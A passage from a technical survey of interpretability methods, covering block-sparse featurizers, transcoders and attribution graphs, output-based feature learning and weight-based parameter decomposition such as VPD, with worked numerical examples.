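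The 0.71 is the best score from 24 combinations of training settings, compared on these same tests. That selection doesn't explain the lead over SAE clusters, because 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56, and the SAE figure is also the best of several settings. The choice of text mattered more. The best score in their comparison fell to 0.61 when they collected activations on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of a more varied collection. Before any adjustment for size or variance, the SAE clusters concentrated the effect more in two of the five tests.

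These tests check whether one variable acts through one subspace. They don't check selectivity, which is whether changing the subspace affects only that variable, so a subspace could pass while carrying several other variables. This is likely here because Huang and Hahn started with blocks of 32 dimensions. The method could therefore return at most 24 subspaces for GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and in practice it returned 11 to 13. Some had a consistent meaning when the researchers looked at which inputs produced similar values. In one layer, separate subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic.

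Huang and Hahn came closer to testing selectivity in an experiment on two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each model a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and later asked for the field of his prize. The model could answer "Literature" from the text or "Physics" from stored knowledge, and Qwen followed the text about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then altered the prompt in two ways. In one version, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, which kept the text consistent but left the model no stored knowledge to use. In the other, they replaced only the first mention, so the false statement was no longer about Planck but the model could still use its stored knowledge of him.

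Copying one 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen from the prompt with two invented names made the model always answer from the text. Copying the same subspace from the other altered prompt made no difference. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. When the subspaces came from random rotations or principal components instead, those that mattered for one source of knowledge tended to matter for the other too.

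So the two subspaces have separate effects on this choice. But nobody has traced this computation in detail, and Huang and Hahn caution that the subspaces might hold the person's identity, or the fact that a name has occurred before, instead of the knowledge itself. They again kept the best of several settings. They argue that swapping nearly independent subspaces is less likely to put the network into an unnatural state, a known source of misleading results in subspace interventions.

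The paper describes two further limits. Variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, probably occupy far fewer than 32 dimensions, and several of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular, which limits how many there can be, as it does for the factored representations that transformers learned from artificial data.

### Sparse sums of curved surfaces

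Block-sparse featurizers work like SAEs, except that each dictionary entry is a small group of directions, called a block, instead of a single direction. The subspaces spanned by different blocks don't have to be perpendicular.

The method rests on a model of activations that Fel and colleagues take from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Each concept has its own manifold Mᵢ, a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. An activation is the sum of one point from each of the few manifolds that are active:

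x = Σ_{i∈S} mᵢ, with mᵢ ∈ Mᵢ

The activation for a sentence about a Monday in June might combine one point from the ring of weekdays with another from the ring of months. A featurizer has to identify which manifolds are present and the activation's position on each.

An ordinary SAE handles curved features badly because it applies the same sparsity penalty to encoding whether a feature is present and encoding where on it an input lies. Suppose the seven weekdays lie on a ring of radius 1. With one latent per day, the SAE represents each day with a single active latent of strength 1. With latents along two perpendicular axes instead, most days would need two active latents, with a combined strength of up to 1.41. The penalty therefore favors seven separate latents, even if the network uses the ring as one feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this shattering. It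 distinguishes shattering from dilution, where many overlapping latents share each region, and from capture, where a small group of latents covers the whole manifold. Dilution is harder to repair afterwards because the latents' patterns of joint activity don't form clear groups.

To avoid shattering, a penalty should charge for using a concept but not for its position. Fel and colleagues derive one by assuming that each concept lies in a linear subspace with a small number of dimensions b, and that its code z_g gives the coordinates there. The concept is absent with probability 1 − p. When it is present, its code is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. If the activation also contains normally distributed noise with variance σ², the most probable code minimises

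½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p)

The matrix D holds the directions of all the blocks, and x and z are row vectors. The penalty λ depends on how rare the concept is and how many positions it could have, but not on its actual position, because all positions are equally likely under the model. For a concept that is present 1 per cent of the time and whose position can be anywhere in a disc of radius 1, the logarithm is about 5.7, so including the block is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than 11.5σ².

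The derivation justifies the penalty when the right blocks are already known, but not the claim that training will find them. Searching every combination of blocks is also impractical, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations:

- The Vanilla version computes z = Π_k(xW + b), where Π_k keeps the k blocks with the longest codes and sets the rest to zero. Here b is a learned bias, and the encoder W and decoder D are free to differ.
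- The Grassmannian version computes z = Π_k(γxDᵀ). It uses the decoder's own directions as the encoder, keeps the directions within each block perpendicular, and learns a single scaling factor γ.
- The Group Lasso version computes z = sh_θ(xW + b), where sh_θ shortens every block's code by θ and removes codes shorter than that. Its loss also includes a penalty on the total length of the codes.

For example, take two blocks with the codes (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), which have lengths of 5 and 0.5. With k = 1, the first two versions keep (3, 4) unchanged. With θ = 1, the Group Lasso version shrinks it to (2.4, 3.2), much as the original ReLU SAE shrinks real features. All three versions remove the second block. None of them applies ReLU to single coordinates, because some points on a ring have negative coordinates, which ReLU would set to zero.

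### What the blocks recover

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations made from lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a Top-K SAE and a best achievable score of 0.99. The data satisfy the method's assumptions, so the result shows that training can find the right blocks when those assumptions hold. The comparison also puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because one latent can't reconstruct a two-dimensional shape.

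To compare dictionaries on real activations, they used the principle of minimum description length, which favors the dictionary that describes the data in the fewest bits. The activations came from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They counted the bits needed to specify the active blocks, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in specifying which parts of the dictionary are active. With three directions per block, naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 selects 30 directions from 3,000 and takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active latents out of 3,000 individually takes about 239. Larger blocks also leave less error but need more numbers per code.

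Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. In a separate measurement that allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the average block effectively used about three. That average comes from one image model and may reflect the spatial nature of its tasks. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language or video if applied directly.

Their best-known example concerns the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide the range even more finely, but a single block covered every orientation. When the researchers rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, and three simple waves accounted for 89 per cent of its variance. One wave repeats every 180 degrees, which could explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve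 and the same curve upside down.

Researchers looked for blocks in DINOv3 that track lighting. They rendered 12 objects under a moving artificial sun and found that, for every object, one block's strength followed the amount of light and another's followed the amount of shadow. Because they controlled the scene, they could rule out the object's identity as the cause. The experiment shows what the blocks respond to, but because the researchers didn't change the blocks directly, it doesn't show what the network uses them for.

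### Splitting and merging again

Blocks only partly solve the problems of SAEs. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version on 128 artificial features, half lines and half curved, with four present at a time. The featurizer had twice as many blocks as there were features, and each block had enough dimensions to represent any one feature. Its average recovery score was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for a single SAE latent.

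Grouping the SAE's latents after training made the comparison fairer and raised the SAE's score to 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE fell to 0.59 but the block method stayed at 0.77. The block method therefore still does better, but by much less than the comparison with single latents suggests.

Each feature was recovered by a single block in at least one of ten training runs, but the same feature often split between two blocks in another run. The two blocks were nearly perpendicular, and each covered part of the shape's variation. Features split even when they were independent, and changing the number of blocks didn't prevent it. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature split.

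Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature at about the same time and grew more similar, then diverged until they complemented each other. Each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which may reinforce small differences between them, but the researchers don't fully understand the process.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already selected. If the overlap later becomes large, the method permanently assigns the feature to the block it has selected more often in these comparisons. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

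Blocks can also merge features. The method penalizes a block only once, however many of its dimensions are in use, so separate features that fit inside one block can share the penalty. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that held up to three unrelated straight-line features, so steering such a block could change all of them. They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there, even though a better arrangement had a lower loss.

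Labels can help with splitting. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of objects in photographs to choose the starting directions of blocks and to reward blocks that respond to one kind of object. An AI model then compared pairs of image regions that most strongly activated a block. It judged that 93.4 per cent of pairs shared a specific meaning, compared with 67.9 per cent for a simpler version trained with the same labels and 59.9 per cent for the Vanilla version without labels.

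Some of the benefit carried over to objects whose labels Chang and Krutsylo had left out of training. The best block for such an object detected it in 66.1 per cent of the image crops that contained it, compared with 59.2 per cent for the simpler labelled version, with false alarms at about 5 per cent for both. But in a larger dictionary, the guidance reduced the variance explained from 80.4 to 76.9 per cent. The method also needs people to outline objects first, so it is no longer unsupervised.

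### Interventions on blocks

The block-sparse loss, like the SAE's, doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations. Fel and colleagues describe their analysis of DINOv3 and InceptionV1 as purely statistical. They ran a causal test on SDXL, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. They found a block for pretzels, prompted the model for a picture of a pretzel, and fixed the block at different values that it takes in ordinary use. The picture changed with the value. For hats, men and coffee, they laid a grid over the curved region that the block's values occupy, and neighbouring points on the grid produced similar pictures.

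This shows that position within a block can affect the output. It doesn't establish selectivity, because the researchers presented examples and did not measure how much the rest of the picture changed. They also didn't steer two blocks together to see whether their effects add, as disjointness requires. They argue that staying within the region a block normally occupies keeps the pictures natural, but they support this only with the examples. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison with SAEs to models that control robots. It reports blocks for what the robot perceives, the position of its own body and its progress through a task, and uses the method for steering.

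Jerpelea and Ananthram ablated and inserted blocks in the image models DINOv3 and CLIP. The blocks affected the features they were supposed to represent, but most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to ablate quite a few together to see the effect. A single block in these models was therefore usually not a unit that could be changed on its own. Their account of these experiments is brief and gives no figures.

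Chang and Krutsylo also found that removing blocks weakened recognition of the matching objects. However, they measured recognition from the output of linear probes they had trained on DINOv3's activations, rather than from the output of later layers, so the test doesn't show whether DINOv3 itself uses the blocks.

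## Features learned from their effect on the output

SAEs and block-sparse featurizers are trained without regard to the network's output, so a latent can closely track a property of the text without affecting that output. Several methods try to prevent this by including the effect on the output in the training loss or in the quantity they decompose.

### Latents that track grammar without controlling it

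In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) studied the problem with three artificial languages whose rules they knew completely: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and simple English sentences. They trained a small two-layer transformer on each language until more than 99 per cent of its output followed the rules, then trained SAEs on the activations between the two layers.

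Some latents matched the rules well. In the arithmetic model, one latent was active exactly when the text needed one more expression to be complete. The English model had latents for each part of speech. Menon and colleagues tested the latents' effects by holding one at a fixed value while the model generated text. Holding the arithmetic latent at its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression. But when a text needed four more, the model wrote four, whether the latent was held at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective latent had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech.

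The second layer received only the SAE's reconstruction in these tests, so the missing information can't have been in the reconstruction error, but it may have been in other latents. The tests therefore show that these single latents don't control the properties they track, but not that the model ignores those properties.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's loss. Let l₁ and l₂ be the codes of two tokens in the same text, and let g(l) be the model's output scores when it continues from code l. The new term is

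L_caus = ‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and l₂ is the code closest to l₁. A blend of two codes should produce the same blend of their outputs. If g(l) = l², for example, the codes 0 and 2 give the outputs 0 and 4, but the code halfway between them gives 1 instead of 2, so the penalty is 1. A linear g has no penalty. Since effects add in a linear system, the term favours disjointness. It does nothing directly for selectivity.

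With this term, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the expected effects. For example, raising the adjective latent produced more nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted noticeably. The method also found no such latents for nouns, or for anything in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues suggest that the term favours features that act through the MLP, which is closer to linear than attention is. An adjective is always followed by a noun, but what follows a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs attention to work out. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept.

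### Training on the model's predictions

A more direct approach is to train the SAE on the network's final output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's output and run the rest of the network, whose weights stay fixed. The loss is

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

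Here y is the original model's probabilities for the next token, ŷ is its probabilities with the SAE inserted, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual sparsity penalty applies to the code z, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct the activation.

The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Each started with 46,080 latents.

| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents still in use | Increase in prediction loss |
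|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

SAEs trained to preserve the model's output needed fewer than half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same damage to predictions. An ordinary SAE therefore uses many of its active latents for variation that hardly affects the model's predictions.

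However, the SAE in the second row produced activations in later layers that were far from the original ones, so the network may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Its latents also changed from one random seed to another, which suggests that many different dictionaries give the same output. Braun and colleagues therefore penalized differences from the original activations in later layers. The resulting SAE, in the third row, kept most of the savings, learned similar latents with different seeds, and matched the later activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

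This loss makes the code as a whole sufficient for the model's predictions, but it doesn't require any single latent to be selective, so it still favours combined latents like the "red triangle" one.

### Transcoders

A transcoder learns a step of the computation instead of a description of one activation. It receives the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

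loss = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The result is a wider version of the layer in which only a few units are active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports results similar to or slightly better than those of SAEs in all six comparisons on FLUX.1, an image generator.

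Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. When an SAE latent feeds into an MLP, it influences many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect depends on what else is active. With transcoders in two layers, latent i in the earlier layer adds zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of latent j in the later one, ignoring attention and the rescaling that transformers apply between layers. Here dᵢ is the direction latent i writes and eⱼ is the direction latent j reads. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only zᵢ changes with the text. Each latent's contribution to latent j's input is separate from the others, but their effects may not be separate after the ReLU.

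Models often repeat similar features in several consecutive layers, which makes such traces long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a_{ℓ′}

Here a_{ℓ′} contains the latents that read from layer ℓ′, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the prediction error at every layer together with a sparsity penalty. The route from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

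The replacement is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million latents on an 18-layer language model and used them to replace all its MLPs at once. They tested the new model on harder cases, in which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent, and its top prediction matched the original's in 50 per cent of them. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds of transcoder worked well in the last few layers of an image model but poorly when they replaced every layer. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports recovering 82 to 89 per cent of a protein model's original performance.

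### Circuits for a dataset and for a single prompt

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, link SAE latents into a network of causes and effects. They start with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure m of the output, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent is the change in m when they replace its value a on the first prompt with its value a′ on the second:

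IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The exact version needs a separate run for every latent, while the approximation on the right estimates the effects of all latents from a few runs. If a latent goes from 1 to 3 and the slope is 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.4. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues average the slope over ten points between the two values. They then average the effects over a dataset and keep the latents and connections whose average effect is above a threshold.

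In the circuits of latents, about 100 units explained most of Pythia 70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. Explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison probably favours the latents. Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including those of the residual stream, and Arora and colleagues found that the choice of coordinates makes a large difference. The circuits of latents also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as units, and removing those errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the models.

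Such circuits can still be useful. In one test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. They reduced its reliance on gender by ablating the latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task.

Ameisen and colleagues instead build an attribution graph for a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, add back its errors, and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output on the prompt exactly. The strength of each connection in the graph is one latent's activity times a weight, and the strengths of the connections into a latent add up to its input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph contains paths to the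 answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through latents that promote saying the word's first letter.

A graph that matches the network exactly on one prompt may not describe it on others. Suppose an attention head passes on a feature a with weight b, so that y = ab. On a prompt where a = 3 and b = 0.9, the graph shows a contribution of 2.7. On a prompt where b = 0, the same feature contributes nothing. Even on the first prompt, the graph omits any feature that affects y by changing b, because b is frozen. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

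Graphs of active latents also leave out what the model has suppressed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that latents for familiar names switched off "can't answer" latents. The inactivity of the "can't answer" latents helps explain the output, but the graph omits inactive latents by default. The latents involved can also differ between prompts that look alike. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them.

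Researchers can get a more general account by studying the fixed weights between latents. This worked for addition, where latents for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" feed latents for answers ending in 5. In other cases, Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret, partly because of interference. Averaging a latent's effects over a dataset also gives a more general account, but it can hide effects that vary between inputs. For example, a latent that raises a score by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

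### When the replacement takes another route

The main objection to these methods is that a replacement can produce the right outputs by a different computation than the original network uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list by different steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. In the first layer, four neurons e, f, g and h detect the differences. Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and exactly one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer computes

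i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders recovered the two steps.

The network and its replacement respond differently to interventions. If both pairs differ and we set e, f, g and h to zero, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the replacement's answer stays at 1 because it no longer depends on them.

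The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of all the vectors a latent writes, concatenated into one. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers therefore counts as √9 = 3, while nine separate latents that each write one of those vectors would count as 9. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

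The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B correctly completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence, with "sell". Ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Turning these down changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the true computation is unknown, so the ordinary transcoders could be the misleading ones. But the steering experiment shows that the directions the ordinary transcoders found affect the model's output.

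Ameisen and colleagues anticipated the objection and hoped that training on varied text and matching every layer, rather than just the output, would keep the replacement close to the original. The hand-built network shows that matching every layer isn't enough. Their stronger reply is to test the graphs on the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. Graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to test each important link in the original network.

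In the online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, one reader argued that a transcoder taking a different route from the network's matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. That exception is important for causal separability because interventions put the network into unusual states. The researchers suggest a separate penalty for each layer a latent writes to. Another reader tried this on a Qwen 3 model and saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers.

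Decomposing the network's own weights avoids training a substitute for its layers. So does measuring how the original units contribute to the output.

### Decomposing contributions

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call their version CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. If a network's output is y = 3h₁ − h₃ and its activations are (1, 5, 2), the contributions are (3, 0, −2), which add up to the output. The second unit is the most active but contributes nothing. For nonlinear networks, they use integrated gradients, a method that adds up each unit's effect in small steps from a reference state to the actual one, so the contributions still sum to the output.

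They applied this to ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each of 50,000 images, they calculated how much each channel (a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) contributed to the network's highest class score. They then used an SAE to decompose these contributions, instead of the activations, into "modes", which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

Modes learned from contributions matched image classes better than modes learned from activations. This is partly by construction, because the contributions are to the score of the class the network chose. The ablations are better evidence. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues removed 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. Across classes, modes learned from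 contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes learned from activations. However, choosing the modes required class labels, and ablation worked less well in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

### Learning from behaviours and from pairs

Two other methods look for a small number of concepts instead of a large dictionary. Both papers on these methods cite Menon and colleagues' study as a reason to doubt that SAEs recover concepts uniquely.

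Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, start by sorting inputs into classes by the model's behaviour. In their main example, a model predicts from a biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its output is yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for occupations in between it depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour. A concept distinguishes two classes if swapping that concept alone can turn one behaviour into the other and swapping any other concept can't. Gender, for example, distinguishes the two classes for the in-between occupations.

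The method compresses the final layer's activation into a few numbers ẑ and trains them on two objectives. They must predict the class of behaviour with a simple linear model, and for each pair of classes k and l, some examples must satisfy

ẑ_l ≈ ẑ_k + δ_kl

where δ_kl is a learned shift with only one non-zero entry. Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts if each one distinguishes some pair of classes by itself.

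With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, the degree to which each learned number captures only one concept. The two SAE latents that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49, and latents chosen using concept labels scored at most 0.76. But Goyal and colleagues simulated the behaviour from known genders and occupations, so the test doesn't show what drives Llama's own answers. They also studied Llama's real refusals and obtained two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They didn't intervene on either axis, so the study doesn't show whether changing them would change the refusals.

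Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on differences between pairs of texts. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" share a shape and an object, so the difference between their activations involves only three concepts. If δ is that difference, the method minimises

‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², with the average of ‖r(δ)‖₁ at most β

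where the encoder r and the decoder q are both linear apart from constants. Each decoder direction should then change one concept, so the aim is selectivity. The loss doesn't include the model's output. The pairs take the place of interventions, and the theory requires, among other things, that no two concepts always change together.

The advantage was largest when concepts were correlated. On one such dataset, the learned directions had a correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for SAEs. On prompts about refusal, the learned directions scored 0.62 and SAEs 0.61, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.90. Joshi and colleagues' tests on real text used benchmarks with ready-made contrasting pairs, although they say that any two texts can form a pair. Two random texts may differ in so many ways that sparsity offers little help. The theory also assumes that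 the number of changing concepts is known. When the encoder had more dimensions than there were changing concepts, the match with the true concepts dropped substantially, although steering became more accurate.

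## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A network's weights and nonlinear functions carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. SAEs describe these results. Transcoders reproduce them with a new, wider layer, which can compute the right outputs in a different way from the original network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into a sum of parts and identifies which parts are needed for each input. It keeps the network's original nonlinear functions. The goal is any-combination ablatability, which means that removing any combination of the unneeded parts, partially or completely, should preserve the output.

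### From APD to VPD

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. It looks for parameter components that sum to the network's weights. Only a few components should matter for each input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few weight matrices. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, keeps the k most important, and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves.

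*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and even in toy models APD found the right components only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor estimate of how much a component matters. The paper's replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, learns to predict how far each piece can be removed, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts. It recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model tested, including two that APD could hardly handle. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents a related method that finds directions in weight space by reconstructing gradients rather than the weights.

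Bushnaq and colleagues found that random removal was too weak a test for language models. A decomposition could pass it even though an optimiser could find removals that made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for the most damaging removals during training. It also penalises pieces that perform several unrelated functions. VPD was the first of the three methods to decompose a complete language model.

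### Pieces, importances and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one piece of the matrix. It multiplies the direction u_c by v_c · x, the dot product of v_c and the incoming activation x. The remainder Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the pieces. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows the pieces to separate mechanisms in superposition.

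A second network, trained alongside the pieces, assigns each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every token. A value of 0 is a prediction that we can remove the piece there, fully or partially, without changing the output. A value of 1 is a prediction that we can't remove any of it. To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, with 0 ≤ r_c ≤ 1

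so the mask can take any value from g_c to 1. The remainder Δ gets a mask too, and its importance is always 0.

For example, suppose a layer has two pieces, one that doubles the first input and one that triples the second. The next step subtracts 0.5 from each result and applies ReLU. The table shows three cases in which r is 0.5 for both pieces.

| Input | Importances | Masks | Layer's result | Output | Original output |
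|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.15) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1.4, 0.15) | (0.9, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) |

In the first row, the second piece is active, but ReLU discards its contribution, so an importance of 0 is correct. In the second row, the output is wrong because the first piece's importance is too low, so training will raise that importance. The third row has a different input, for which the second piece affects the output, so it needs an importance of 1.

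Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

- The random reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, with every r drawn at random.
- The adversarial reconstruction loss is the same divergence, with an optimiser choosing the values of r that make it as large as possible.
- The importance loss is Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens. It pushes importances towards 0. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, because high values are easier to optimise and low values come closer to counting the pieces in use.
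- The frequency loss is Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n_c), also averaged over tokens, where n_c is the sum of gᵖ for piece c over the whole batch. It charges extra for pieces that many tokens need.
- The remainder loss is the average squared entry of Δ, which keeps the remainder small.

The frequency loss discourages unrelated mechanisms from sharing a rank-one piece, which can sometimes happen without it. Suppose two mechanisms each matter on 256 different tokens in a batch, with no overlap. Before averaging, the importance loss is 512 whether they share a piece or not. The frequency loss is 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,609, for one shared piece, and 2 × 256 × log₂ 257, or about 4,099, for two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of such sharing in pieces that had one function when v · x was positive and another when it was negative.

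Finding the worst masks from scratch at every training step would take too much compute, so the optimiser keeps its values of r from one batch to the next and improves them with three steps of gradient ascent each time. The random masks are still useful because they keep training from stalling early and from neglecting typical removals in favour of the worst ones.

In the main experiment, the dimensions of the network that predicts the importances imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. This network takes in activations from every layer, so it has access to nearly everything the model has computed and could select pieces that happen to produce the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that near-perfect reconstruction would be trivial if they trained with the importances themselves as masks. The random and adversarial masks make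 this shortcut harder because the output also has to stay correct when other pieces are partly switched on.

### Why larger dictionaries should not split pieces

In an SAE, splitting a broad latent into narrow ones can lower the loss. Requiring that the unneeded pieces of a weight matrix can be ablated in any combination should remove that incentive. Suppose a matrix doubles every vector in the plane that contains the weekday ring. Two pieces, one for each axis of the plane, can do this, and both are necessary for most days.

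Suppose we use seven pieces instead, each of which reads one day's direction d and writes 2d. On any given day, the matching piece alone produces the correct output, but the directions overlap, so the other six also respond and all seven together give 7d. The remainder Δ would have to subtract 5d to bring this back to 2d. Since VPD can remove Δ while leaving the other six pieces on, the output can be 3.5 times too large. We could shrink the seven pieces until they add up to the right matrix, but then no piece produces 2d alone, and every day needs all seven. The two original pieces therefore give a lower loss.

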